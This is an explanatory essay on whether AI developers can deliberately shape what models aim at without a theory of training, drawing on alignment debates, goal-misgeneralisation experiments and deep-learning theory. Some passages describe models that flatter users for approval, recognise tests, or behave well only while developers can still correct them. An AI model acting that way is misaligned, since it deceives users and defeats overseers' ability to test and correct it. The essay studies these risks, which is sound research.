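# Why the lack of a theory of machine-learning training limits how deliberately developers can shape model objectives

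## What does the argument claim?

Modern AI systems get their behaviour from training, an automatic process that adjusts a program until it scores well on material its developers have chosen. AI alignment is the field that studies how to make such systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Researchers in the field disagree about how far training lets developers decide a system's aims. One position is that developers can shape those aims but have poor tools for doing so, because they lack a theory of how training produces its results.

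That position comes from an exchange between three researchers. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons to expect catastrophe from such systems, he compared training with natural selection. Selection optimised our ancestors only for inclusive genetic fitness (roughly, how many copies of their genes they and their relatives passed on), yet humans do not pursue genetic fitness, and they invented contraception. Yudkowsky expects the same of training, so a system optimised hard for one quantity need not pursue it. In June 2022 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had helped to develop training from human feedback, called the comparison weak. He wrote that the most important difference is that "we can deliberately shape ML [machine learning]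 training", much as breeders shape animals.

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of learning agents, reviewed Christiano's post for the 2022 Review of the online forum LessWrong. She agreed with him in principle, but replied that "the lack of theoretical basis means we don't have great tools for it". She explained that nobody knows what conditions the data and the scoring must meet for a trained model to behave well on new inputs. Christiano had already conceded much of this in his post, where he described the relevant questions as subtle and said that researchers mostly do not know the answers yet. The two disagree less about how little is known now than about how much this matters and whether researchers will learn enough in time by building one system after another.

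### How training works

Ajeya Cotra, in *Supplement to “Why AI alignment could be hard”*, describes machine learning as a search over programs. The developer supplies a template with blanks, some training data, a measure of performance and an algorithm that looks for a good way to fill in the blanks, whereas an ordinary programmer writes out the instructions. Cotra's simplest template is a straight line, y = a·x + b, which might predict ice-cream sales from temperature. The blanks a and b are the parameters, and each pair of values gives a different program. A neural network is the same kind of template with more blanks. Cotra's smallest example, which turns three numbers into two using weighted sums in two layers, has ten parameters, while a large language model has billions.

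The loss is a number that measures how badly the model does on the training data. Gradient descent lowers it step by step. For each parameter, the algorithm computes how the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly while the others stayed fixed; the full list of these rates of change is the gradient. It then moves all the parameters a little in the direction that reduces the loss:

θ_new = θ_old − η · ∇L(θ_old)

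Here θ stands for all the parameters, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. In practice the algorithm estimates the gradient from a small batch of data at each step and repeats the step many times, and no person picks the value of any parameter.

Language models go through several rounds of training. The best public record of a full sequence comes from the Allen Institute for AI, which releases its models with their data and code. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the institute trained two models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. The first stage is pretraining, in which the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) of existing text. The loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. The Olmo team prepared about 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages,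 scientific papers, code and other text for this stage. The smaller model took well over a million steps, at roughly 4 million tokens a batch. Two shorter stages followed, one on 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, and the other on long documents. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text a user gives it.

Post-training turns a base model into an assistant through stages of fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data or rewards. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark built on an earlier model of the same family, defines the usual methods. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts paired with good responses and train the model on them with the same next-token loss used to train the base model. Preference training uses pairs of responses to one prompt, with a judgement about which is better. In reinforcement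 learning from human feedback, the original form of preference training, developers first train a reward model to predict these judgements, then train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs, making the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one.

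In reinforcement learning, the model produces attempts and a reward function scores them. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy that went into Olmo 3, distinguishes the generator, which writes the attempts, from the trainer, which updates the parameters on them. Attempts with high rewards become more probable. When a fixed rule can do the scoring, for instance by checking the answer to a mathematics problem, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Reinforcement learning gives developers less direct control than supervised fine-tuning, in which they supply examples of the behaviour they want. Here they supply only the score, and the model may reach a high score in a way they never considered.

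### What developers choose and what they do not set

Developers choose the data, including how much of each kind to use and how often to repeat it. They also choose the loss or reward and the order of the training stages, which varies among the models that *Represented but misread* (2026) compares. OLMo 2 went through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Apertus 1.5, another fully open model, went through reinforcement learning before DPO and had a further alignment stage at the end. One variant of Olmo 3 received reinforcement learning directly on the base model, with no supervised fine-tuning. Developers also choose the architecture, which is the template itself, and the optimiser with its settings. For Olmo 3, these choices included a limit of 4,096 tokens on how far back three out of every four layers can attend, and a peak learning rate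 twice as high for the larger model as for the smaller.

Developers shape a model's parameters, and the computation those parameters produce, only indirectly, through the choices above. The same is true of generalisation, which is how a trained model behaves on inputs unlike those it was trained on. How much control developers have therefore depends on how well they know the effects of those choices.

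Ettinger and colleagues write that the theory for post-training, and for reinforcement learning in particular, "is less developed", so they have to run multiple experiments to find good settings for a given base model. For supervised fine-tuning of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, they tried four learning rates in parallel, each on 256 processors for 36 hours, and evaluated the results. They ran another such sweep for DPO.

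This developer's testimony that theory is missing supports Kosoy, but only partly. The team was looking for settings that give high benchmark scores, which are easy to compare, and trial and error worked well enough to produce what the team calls the strongest fully open reasoning model of its time. A developer who wants to know what a model will aim at in untested situations has no such score to compare. The stages with the thinnest theory are also becoming more important. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, find that improvements in general-purpose AI come increasingly from techniques that developers apply after the initial training.

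### Three things called "objective"

Much confusion in this debate comes from the word "objective". Suppose a company trains an assistant by rewarding answers that users rate highly, and a user asks whether a business plan is sound.

The training objective is the loss or reward that the training procedure computes and optimises. In this case it is the rating, or a reward model's prediction of the rating. The company knows exactly how its software calculates this number.

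The alignment target is the company's description of the values and behaviour it wants. It might include giving honest and useful advice, even that the plan will lose money. No part of the training procedure computes this target, so the company can only choose ratings, examples and rules that it hopes will stand in for it.

The learned objective is what the trained assistant actually pursues, to the extent that its behaviour across situations can be described as pursuing something. It might be accuracy, the user's approval or sounding confident, since all three tend to earn high ratings. These objectives lead to the same answer for most questions, but they may not for the bad business plan, which an assistant that seeks approval will praise.

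Two gaps separate what the company wants from what it gets. The first is between the alignment target and the training objective. For example, users sometimes give high ratings to flattery. Yudkowsky observes more generally in the MIRI essay that human raters make systematic errors, and that a system which learns faithfully from their feedback learns the errors too. The second gap is between the training objective and the learned objective, and it would remain even if every rating were perfect. Christiano's remark about deliberate shaping concerns both gaps, because a developer can improve the ratings and can also vary the data and the procedure. Kosoy's reply bears mainly on the second. A company can study its raters and correct their errors without any theory of training, but to predict which of several aims the model will learn, it needs to know how training generalises.

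### The steps of the argument

Kosoy compressed her reply into one sentence. Written out in full, it needs at least these steps:

1. Developers choose the data, the order of the stages, the training objective, the architecture and the optimiser, and these choices strongly influence what a model comes to pursue.
2. Developers do not set the learned objective directly. It results from training, and it matters most in situations unlike those in the training data.
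3. To produce a chosen learned objective on purpose, developers must know which choices lead to it. They can know this from a theory that predicts the result, or from trials whose results hold for the situations they care about.
4. No present theory predicts the learned objective of a large model from the choices that went into it.
5. Trials reveal behaviour in the situations that developers test. Without a theory, developers have weak grounds for extending the results to situations that they have not tested.
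6. Therefore developers can influence the learned objective, but they lack good tools for choosing it.

Christiano and Kosoy agree on the argument's first step, which is all that the remark about deliberate shaping covers. The claim about present theory is factual, and research could overturn it. The claim about trials is the most open to dispute. Engineers and breeders have often extended results from tested cases to untested ones with little theory, and someone who trusts testing will ask why AI training should be different. Kosoy thinks experiments are useful, but she holds that they are most useful when a theory exists to interpret them and extend their results, and that such a theory is sorely missing.

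### A weak and a strong reading

The weak version of the argument concludes that developers can shape a model's objectives only imprecisely. They get something near what they want, along with side effects that they did not foresee and discover only after training. Spillover, in which training one trait of a model changes another, would be evidence for this version, as would a need for many attempts before a model behaves as its developers intend. A developer's ability to forecast such effects before training would be evidence against it. Kosoy's sentence about tools commits her to no more than this weak version.

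The strong reading is that developers cannot rely on shaping for very capable systems. This requires further premises, which Yudkowsky supplies in the MIRI essay. Developers must train a system where its mistakes are harmless and then use it where they are not, so its good behaviour has to persist through a large change in conditions. At a dangerous level of capability, a serious failure may leave nobody able to try again. Behaviour is also poor evidence of a system's aims, because a system with the wrong aims could deliberately behave as its developers hope. Yudkowsky supports the claim that training tends to go this way with theoretical considerations and one historical case, human evolution, where Christiano's objection is strongest.

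Other work gives the added premises some independent support. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024) argue that highly general systems, if trained like today's most capable models, could learn goals that reach beyond their fine-tuning data and could appear aligned when they are not. Their position paper is about hypothetical systems, but Bengio and colleagues report that existing models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use, which makes safety testing before release less reliable. They worry that testers will miss dangerous capabilities. A model can recognise a test without having aims of its own to hide, but the finding still makes good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

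The weak reading can be true while the strong one is false. If errors are found early and are easy to correct, developers can reach a good result with an imprecise tool by using it many times, as the Olmo team did with its learning rates. The strong reading holds only if there are errors that stay hidden until late or that nobody can undo. Unexpected side effects of fine-tuning are therefore evidence for the weak reading but, on their own, little evidence for the strong one.

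Kosoy leans towards the strong reading without asserting it. She thinks practical alignment methods could easily generalise in surprising ways, with catastrophic results. She borrows Yudkowsky's rocket analogy, in which a factor the designers overlooked is far more likely to make the rocket explode than to make it fly better. She also believes a mathematical theory could remedy the situation. But Yudkowsky, commenting on her review, wrote that he expects neither experiments on weak systems nor solutions on paper to work, and that humanity should back off and first find ways to augment human intelligence.

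## Why does good behaviour in training not settle what a model aims at?

When a model behaves well in training, its developers know only that it found some way to score well. Usually several learned objectives are compatible with the same training data and score, and they can lead to different behaviour once the inputs change. Researchers call this underdetermination. This is why Kosoy doubts that results from tested situations extend to untested ones. Small experiments show underdetermination most clearly, because researchers can list the candidate solutions in advance and check which one a network learned.

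### One set of data, two rules

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small Transformers (the kind of neural network behind current language models) to label strings of brackets as true or false. Two rules fit the training labels. Under the equal-count rule, a string is true if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. The nested rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones.

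The team left every string on which the rules disagree out of the training data.

| String | Equal-count | Nested | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | true | true | training data, labelled true |
| `((()` | false | false | training data, labelled false |
| `)(` | true | false | only in the later test |

The equal-count rule accepts the string ")(" because it has one bracket of each kind, but the nested rule rejects it because it closes a bracket before opening one.

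All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the training kind, so an ordinary test could not distinguish between them. The researchers then gave each network 1,000 strings on which the rules disagree. Sixty-six networks (24%) followed equal-count on every string. Twenty-eight (10.4%) gave the nested rule's answer at least 90% of the time, but only three of them did so on every string. Eighteen followed a cruder rule, answering true whenever the string began with an opening bracket. The other 158 followed none of these rules that closely.

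The crude rule gets half of the false training strings wrong, so the 18 networks that applied it to unfamiliar strings must have used a better rule on familiar ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the networks learned the crude rule early in training, then learned to suppress it only on strings like those in the data. A network can therefore pass every ordinary test using one rule and apply another to unfamiliar inputs, without any deception. All 18 networks had a single layer and were trained without weight decay, which pushes parameters towards zero.

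Depth and weight decay most influenced which rule a network learned. No one-layer network learned the nested rule, two-layer networks tended towards it, and three-layer networks varied most. Changing only the random starting parameters, or only the order of the data, could also move a network's score on the disputed strings by more than 90 percentage points. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) later trained 100 networks on the original data and again found that most learned the equal-count rule, but that changing the data could shift the proportions.

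Li and colleagues found a similar split in 79 small language models that turned English statements into yes/no questions. In the training sentences, the first auxiliary verb was always the one in the main clause, so a model could learn either to move the first auxiliary to the front or to move the main-clause auxiliary. The two rules give different questions for the statement "My dog who doesn't sing does dance." Moving the main-clause auxiliary gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", while moving the first gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" The models shared one design and differed essentially only in their random seeds. All had perfect accuracy on sentences like those in training, but they fell into two groups, one for each rule.

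The researchers built these ambiguities on purpose, and a large model's training data contain far more examples that could distinguish one rule from another. But the researchers also knew both rules in advance, so they knew which strings to test. Nobody has a list of all the rules that fit a large company's examples of helpful behaviour, so nobody can check which of them the data fail to distinguish.

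### From rules to goals

In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed that underdetermination also affects agents, which act over many steps to bring something about rather than only giving answers as a bracket classifier does. They called the result goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent in a new situation keeps its skills but uses them for a goal its developers did not intend.

Their best-known example is CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the agent starts on the left, jumps over obstacles and enemies, and earns a reward only when it reaches a coin. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, still dodging the obstacles. This happened less often when more of the training levels had the coin in a random place. In another game, the agent used keys to open chests and earned its reward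 from the chests. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key helped it open more chests. When keys were plentiful, the agent kept collecting more than it could use.

In the same year, Rohin Shah and colleagues trained an agent to visit coloured spheres in the right order alongside an expert partner. The agent learned to follow its partner. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that partner too and lost reward.

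These agents were tiny by today's standards, and we cannot infer from their failures how often a large model fails in this way. But the failures show that a correct reward does not guarantee that an agent learns the intended objective. The CoinRun researchers wanted the agent to reach the coin and rewarded exactly that, so the training objective matched the alignment target. The agent failed because the objective it learned differed from the training objective.

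### What behaviour reveals about a reward

"The agent wants to go right" is itself an inference from behaviour, and other descriptions, such as "it wants to reach the final wall", fit the same runs. Inverse reinforcement learning studies such inferences, trying to work out from an agent's behaviour what reward it pursues.

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) found that a large set of reward functions usually fits one policy (the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state), even when the agent is assumed to act optimally. A reward of zero everywhere fits any policy, since no action then does better than another. To choose among the candidates, they added preferences, such as a penalty that favours rewards that are non-zero in only a few states, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. They chose these preferences themselves rather than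 inferring them from the agent's behaviour.

The problem becomes harder if the agent may be irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into a policy π:

p(R) = π

An observer sees only π. Let p be a perfect maximiser, and let −p be the planner that treats any reward as p would treat its negative, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

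(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

A perfect maximiser of a reward function R and a perfect minimiser of −R act identically. Suppose R gives +1 for turning left at a fork and −1 for turning right. The maximiser turns left. −R swaps these values, so the minimiser also turns left. Watching them at more forks would not tell them apart. More generally, any reward function is compatible with any policy, because some planner turns that reward into that policy, even if only one that ignores the reward and always produces the same policy.

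Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation of behaviour does not identify the true reward. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward. By this measure, they argue, the true pair and its opposite are about equally simple, since a program needs little more than two minus signs to turn one into the other. Some absurd pairs are among the shortest, such as a zero reward with a planner that ignores it. The result depends on choosing a reasonable programming language, and they admit that nobody has settled what "reasonable" means. They conclude that an observer needs assumptions about what people plausibly want or how they plausibly err, which behaviour alone cannot supply.

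Armstrong and Mindermann were concerned with machines that infer what humans want, and their result is less troubling for developers who study a model. A developer who knew the model's whole policy would know what it does in every situation, whether the right description is "maximises R" or "minimises −R". The description would start to matter if something changed, for instance if further training improved the planner or someone extracted the reward and gave it to another system. But developers see a large model's behaviour only in a sample of situations, so more varied observation does help them. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, studied agents that plan in a known way and keep their actions somewhat random. An observer can resolve the ambiguity by watching such an agent pursue the same reward in sufficiently different environments, or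 with two different weights on future rewards. Moving the coin in CoinRun likewise worked because it created an environment in which the candidate goals call for different actions.

### How much does counting prove?

Some writers use a counting argument to conclude that training will probably find a wrong solution. They reason that many different systems would pass any given set of tests and only a few of them pursue what the developers intended, so a system that passes probably pursues something else.

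Duncan Sabien, who works at MIRI, gave a version of this argument in an online discussion of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. A commenter asked how MIRI answers Christiano's comparison of training with breeding, and Sabien, giving his own view, replied with the example of tigers. Tigers evolved to hide from prey that cannot tell orange from green, so nothing stopped their fur from becoming bright orange, which humans easily notice. Similarly, he argued, training shapes an AI only along the dimensions that its developers test, and the rest can vary freely. He compared the tests to a few lines on a page and the trained system to a shape that has to fit them. Many shapes fit, he said, and most of them look nothing like the one the developers had in mind.

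Zack M. Davis, a long-time contributor to LessWrong, objected that this leaves out how training selects a solution. The step from "most solutions are wrong" to "training will probably find a wrong one" is valid only if training is about equally likely to find any solution, which it isn't. Infinitely many wild curves pass through ten points on a straight line, yet common methods of curve fitting return something close to the line. Neural networks have a similar inductive bias, a tendency to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Davis argues that many parameter settings compute the same function, and that simple functions correspond to large regions of settings, which gradient descent finds easily. Singular learning theory gives this idea a mathematical form, although Wang and Murfet describe the link to actual training as a hypothesis. So anyone who expects a bad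 result must explain why training would favour a bad function, not just show that many bad functions fit the data.

Davis also thought the counting argument predicts too much failure. Developers now train assistants partly on ratings from another language model. He argued that this should hardly work at all if the outcome were as unpredictable as the picture of the shapes suggests, yet it works well in current products.

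Sabien accepted that the bias towards simple functions is real and gives some grounds for hope, but he thought it too weak to solve the problem. One of his colleagues added that the simplest function that fits the data may look strange to humans and that its simplicity does not make it benign. Davis himself had an example of such strangeness in image classifiers, which often rely on patterns that predict the correct label but that people find counterintuitive. As a result, small changes to a picture can fool a classifier without fooling a person.

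By this point the dispute was much narrower. Davis said that if the real difficulty is that nobody knows which training data imply the wanted behaviour, MIRI should say so. Sabien replied that this ignorance is the only sensible starting assumption, that developers who claim to have chosen the right data must prove it, and that even perfect data would not be enough. Davis accepted that a more sophisticated counting argument might succeed, and he never claimed that aligning a superintelligent system is easy. Both positions were now close to the point Kosoy made in 2022, that nobody knows what conditions the data and the scoring must meet.

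They still disagreed about how regular training is. Davis asked whether the result follows from the architecture and data by principles that researchers can learn, or depends on accidents of the run. He thought that MIRI's writing assumes the second, and he quoted the book's suggestion that an AI's preferences might differ if developers trained it twice. He countered with findings that researchers can often connect the results of separate training runs by a path along which the loss stays low, and that models trained on different data can develop internal representations similar enough to be exchanged between the models.

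The bracket experiment gives some support to both sides. There are 2^1000 ways to label 1,000 strings as true or false, but the networks clustered around a few short rules, even if many followed none of them exactly. That is a strong inductive bias, as Davis would expect. Yet in some settings the random seed alone decided which cluster a network joined, so training twice did give different results. In other settings the results were consistent. Every one-layer network with weight decay learned equal-count, and every two-layer network with the strongest weight decay learned the nested rule, at least approximately. Even in this small task, whether training was regular or chaotic depended on the setting.

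The same experiment shows that knowing training favours simple solutions does little to predict which rule a network will learn. Weight decay should favour simple solutions, but it pushed one-layer and three-layer networks towards the equal-count rule and two-layer networks towards the nested rule. Li and colleagues conclude that which rule is simplest depends on the network and its settings. Without a way to measure simplicity for a given network before training it, researchers can call any result simple afterwards.

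The counting argument therefore shows that a great many unintended solutions would also pass the tests, but not that training is likely to find one. That depends on the inductive bias, which may favour a solution that fits the data but is not the one the developers want. In CoinRun, for example, running to the right was enough to earn the reward in every training level, and it is easier to learn than finding the coin.

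### Can any amount of testing settle a model's aims?

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, makes the stronger claim that testing can at best create an illusion of safety, in the Scientific American opinion essay *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*. He argues that a language model can face an unlimited number of situations, so it could have learned any of infinitely many functions, and tests cover only a tiny fraction of those situations. He compares a model that has learned to tell humans the truth with one that has learned to tell the truth only until midnight on a set date, when it gains power over humans, and to lie after that. All possible evidence from before that date fits both models. Arvan concludes that research on a model's internal workings has the same limit. He thinks that only incentives, deterrence and enforcement, of the kind that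 societies use on people, can make AI behave adequately.

Arvan is right that a finite number of observations never logically excludes every alternative, but this is true of all knowledge from experience. In the 1950s the philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated the point with emeralds, which might be green until some future date and blue afterwards. Similarly, every trial of a medicine is consistent with the medicine turning poisonous next January. We still have good reason to think it will not, because we also know how medicines work and what makes them change. Arvan shows that tests cannot give certainty, but he treats them as if they could give no good evidence. His argument would also count against his own remedy, deterrence, because any evidence that deterrence restrains an AI is equally consistent with deterrence restraining it only until a certain date.

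His argument also has the fault Davis found in the counting argument, because it treats every function that fits the data as equal. A network that starts lying after an arbitrary date must contain the date and a second way of behaving, and ordinary training doesn't reward it for developing either. Unrewarded behaviour sometimes survives, as it did in the 18 bracket networks with the crude rule. But none of the one-layer networks trained with weight decay learned the rule, so a developer who knew this could have avoided it.

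Researchers can also look for evidence inside a network. Li and colleagues examined their networks' attention heads, the components that determine how much weight a network gives to each symbol in the string. They used only strings of the training kind, on which both rules agree. In some networks they found heads that tracked whether closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones. Among the two-layer and three-layer networks, 96% of those with such a head followed the nested rule on most of the disputed strings. About a third of the networks that followed the nested rule on most of those strings had no such head. Checking for these heads also helped somewhat to predict the behaviour of networks with held-back combinations of depth and weight decay, for which predictions from those settings alone were little better than chance.

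This contradicts Arvan's claim that researchers cannot learn anything reliable about unfamiliar situations from evidence in familiar ones. But it is far from a method for large models, because Li and colleagues had hundreds of networks whose rules they could check, and they knew which two rules to look for. The heads were also a sign of the rule but not always its cause. When the team disabled the attention patterns of networks with one common type of head, those networks followed the nested rule more often.

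The condition of gaining power in Arvan's example is harder to dismiss than the date, which is arbitrary. Yudkowsky and Ngo and colleagues raise the possibility that a model with an unintended goal might behave well only while its developers can still correct it. The same goal would produce its behaviour both before and after they lose that ability, so the model needs no second rule, and a bias towards simple solutions gives little protection. A thousand more tests would add little evidence if the model could recognise them as tests. Whether training tends to produce such a model depends on the inductive bias of training, which neither Arvan's logic nor a count of the possible goals can establish.

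## What can the theory of deep learning predict today?

Developers need a theory that predicts the inductive bias of training, and nobody has one for large models. Theorists can predict other things about training, some of them accurately. A recent survey of their results, *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026), argues that researchers are already assembling a mathematical theory of training, which it calls learning mechanics. This theory predicts aggregate quantities such as the average loss, much as the physics of gases predicts pressure without following each molecule.

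The fourteen authors are optimistic partly because researchers can record every parameter, gradient and output of a network while it learns, which is possible in few other sciences. They think prediction is hard because the parts of a network interact in complex ways. They group the evidence for an emerging theory into five bodies of work.

### Networks simple enough to solve

A deep linear network is a neural network without the nonlinear steps between its layers:

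f(x) = W_L ⋯ W_2 W_1 x

Each W is a matrix of parameters. The network can compute only linear functions of x, but the effect of changing one matrix depends on all the others, so it shows much of the training behaviour of ordinary networks. In 2014 Saxe and colleagues solved the equations for this training and found that the network learns the patterns linking inputs to outputs one at a time, strongest first. If the parameters start small, the loss plateaus before the network learns each pattern, then drops. The time on the plateau is inversely proportional to the pattern's strength (a singular value of the correlations between inputs and outputs), so a pattern a quarter as strong takes four times as long to emerge.

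This theory predicts the full learning curve of every pattern, and experiments match it. But the exact solution assumes uncorrelated inputs, a special starting point, and gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps and no random sampling of the data. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) notes that earlier theory had not worked out how random sampling affects fully connected networks, even linear ones.

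Developers can still use solvable models to learn what to look for in networks that nobody can solve. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) studied Muon, an optimiser that is popular because it trains networks quickly. Muon rescales each update to be equally large in every direction the update contains. A linear network trained with a simplified version of Muon learns all the patterns at once and at the same speed, so it loses the bias towards learning strong patterns first.

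The team then trained an ordinary, nonlinear image classifier on handwritten digits. Each training image also had one bright pixel whose position indicated the label, so a network could learn to use either the digit or the pixel. On test images where the two disagreed, the network trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD, gradient descent on small random batches) mostly relied on the digit, while one trained with Muon on the same data mostly relied on the pixel. Making the pixel brighter during training removed SGD's advantage, as the theory would suggest, because the pixel had become the stronger pattern.

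In a second experiment, Dragutinović and colleagues trained a linear network with seven sources of input and seven kinds of output on only 14 of the 49 possible pairings. One simple rule covered all the pairings. The network also handled the unseen pairings when trained with SGD, but it memorised the 14 when trained with simplified Muon, even though its training loss was just as low.

In these small cases of underdetermination, a theory helped researchers anticipate the outcome. The prediction for the digits was only qualitative because the team could not measure the strength of the digit or the pixel in advance. They assumed strengths for both and compared the shapes of the resulting curves with those of the measured curves.

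### Infinitely wide networks

Many equations become simpler when a theorist lets the number of neurons in each layer grow without limit. With the usual scaling of the starting parameters, each parameter of an infinitely wide network barely moves during training, but the tiny changes add up to a large change in the output. The network then behaves like its linear approximation around the starting parameters θ₀. Suppose it takes one gradient step, with learning rate η and squared error as the loss, on an example x′ whose correct output is y′. Its output on any other input x changes by

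Δf(x) = −η · K(x, x′) · (f(x′) − y′), where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

The function K, called the neural tangent kernel, measures how much training on one input changes the network's output on another. Theorists can use K and the training data to calculate the trained network's output on any input without training the network. If they also know how the inputs are structured, they can predict the average test error for any function the network might have to learn. Simon and colleagues report that these predictions closely match experiments.

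But this network never learns new features. Its internal responses to an input stay as they were at the start of training. Real networks adapt theirs to the data, so the theory often overestimates how much data they need. Scaling the final layer differently gives a second infinite limit, in which features do change. In the survey's example, a network of 200 neurons learns to imitate a network of three. The 200 neurons turned to line up with the three when the multiplier on the output was small, but hardly moved when it was large, even though the loss still fell.

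Theorists call the two regimes rich and lazy. Pretraining needs the rich regime, which is much harder to analyse mathematically. But the survey cites recent evidence that fine-tuning language models is close to the lazy regime. If this holds up, the stage in which developers try to instil values may be easier to analyse than pretraining.

### Loss and learning rates at scale

Developers get the most practical use out of scaling laws. Within one family of architectures, the test loss falls as a power of the model's size, the amount of data and the computation spent on training. For model size N, the law has the form

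L(N) ≈ (N₀ / N)^a

with constants N₀ and a that researchers fit to measurements. If a were 0.1, a tenfold increase in size would multiply the loss by about 0.79, and so would the next tenfold increase. The measured losses lie close to a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes, so a developer who has trained a few small models can extrapolate to a large one. Simon and colleagues admit that nobody knows why the loss follows a power law or what sets the exponent. No framework can reliably derive the exponent from the data and the architecture in realistic settings.

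Theorists understand some other regularities better. When a network trains by gradient descent on its full dataset, the sharpest curvature of the loss rises to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and stays close to that value. It stops there because gradient descent is unstable at higher curvatures. On the loss ½ax², for example, each step multiplies x by 1 − ηa, so x overshoots the minimum by more each time if the curvature a exceeds 2/η. In real networks, these growing oscillations push the parameters towards flatter regions, which brings the curvature back down.

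The theory of very wide networks has also reduced the compute needed to choose a learning rate. If the learning rate is η₀ · width^c, the theory gives the exponent c (and similar exponents for the starting parameters) that keeps features changing at a steady rate as the network gets wider. A developer can then find a good η₀ on a small model and reuse it on a large one. The survey reproduces experiments on transformers of several widths, in which the best learning rate stayed nearly constant under this scheme but fell with width under the standard one. The transferred settings are close to optimal when both models are wide enough, but the theory describes infinitely wide networks and doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at practical widths.

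The Olmo 3 team still had to find its post-training learning rates by trial.

### Similar representations in different models

The last body of work concerns similarities between models that different teams built in different ways. Image generators with different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise. Huh and colleagues found in 2024 that as language models improve, their representations (the internal activity that encodes inputs) become more like those of vision models.

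Researchers measure how similarly two models arrange the same set of inputs, and they can predict the direction of the trend in this similarity better than its size. How similar the models appear depends heavily on the measure, and Simon and colleagues list finding the right one as an open problem.

Zack Davis relied on findings like these when he argued that training is more regular than MIRI supposes. Such findings give some reason to expect that what researchers learn from one model will carry over to others. But models with similar representations can still have different aims. For example, two assistants could represent both the truth and the user's approval in the same way, while one pursues the truth and the other pursues approval.

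### What theorists have yet to explain

The survey ends with ten open directions that the authors expect a mechanics of learning to resolve within the next decade. Three of them are direct obstacles to predicting which objectives a model will learn.

One is a theory of natural data. A network's behaviour depends on the structure of its training text, and nobody knows which statistics of that text determine what the network learns. Another is the simplicity bias. Researchers widely believe that training favours simple functions, but they have made this precise only in very specific settings, and they disagree on whether to measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program, the size of a circuit, the size of the parameters or something else. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) also finds that researchers use several inequivalent notions of the bias, such as a tendency to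 learn slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones. The effects of weight decay in the bracket experiment illustrate the problem.

The third gap is that features have no agreed mathematical definition, though researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out the internal mechanisms of trained networks, use the term constantly. Without a definition, theorists cannot derive when a network will form a feature for honesty.

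Simon and colleagues liken learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals to psychology. In their comparison, physics is furthest from psychology, with biology in between. They point out that functions with a human meaning, such as telling dogs from cats by their pixels, are hard to describe mathematically. They believe in theory and list foundations for AI safety among its aims, so their admission that it is still far from the study of a model's goals supports Kosoy's premise more strongly than the same remark from a sceptic would.

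### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe has developed over more than two decades, does directly address the choice between solutions. It deals with models in which many parameter settings compute the same function. Simon and colleagues see it as a different set of tools for the same goal as learning mechanics.

The theory describes Bayesian learning, which assigns probabilities to all parameter settings instead of adjusting a single network. The learner starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the settings. It multiplies the probability of each setting w by exp(−n·L(w)), where n is the number of training examples and L(w) is the average loss on them, then rescales the total to one to get the posterior. A region of settings can have a large share of the posterior because it contains a setting that fits the examples very well, or because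 it contains a great many settings that fit nearly as well.

The local learning coefficient, written λ, measures the second of these. As ε gets smaller, the volume of parameter settings near a solution whose loss is within ε of the solution's own shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ. With one parameter w, a loss of w² and ε = 0.0001, these settings run from −0.01 to 0.01. The width of that interval is proportional to the square root of ε, so λ is 1/2. With a loss of w⁴, the interval runs from −0.1 to 0.1 and its width is proportional to the fourth root of ε, so λ is 1/4. A lower λ means a simpler solution, with more nearby settings that have almost the same loss. In an ordinary statistical model where all d parameters matter, λ is d/2, so one can think of λ as half the effective number of parameters at a solution.

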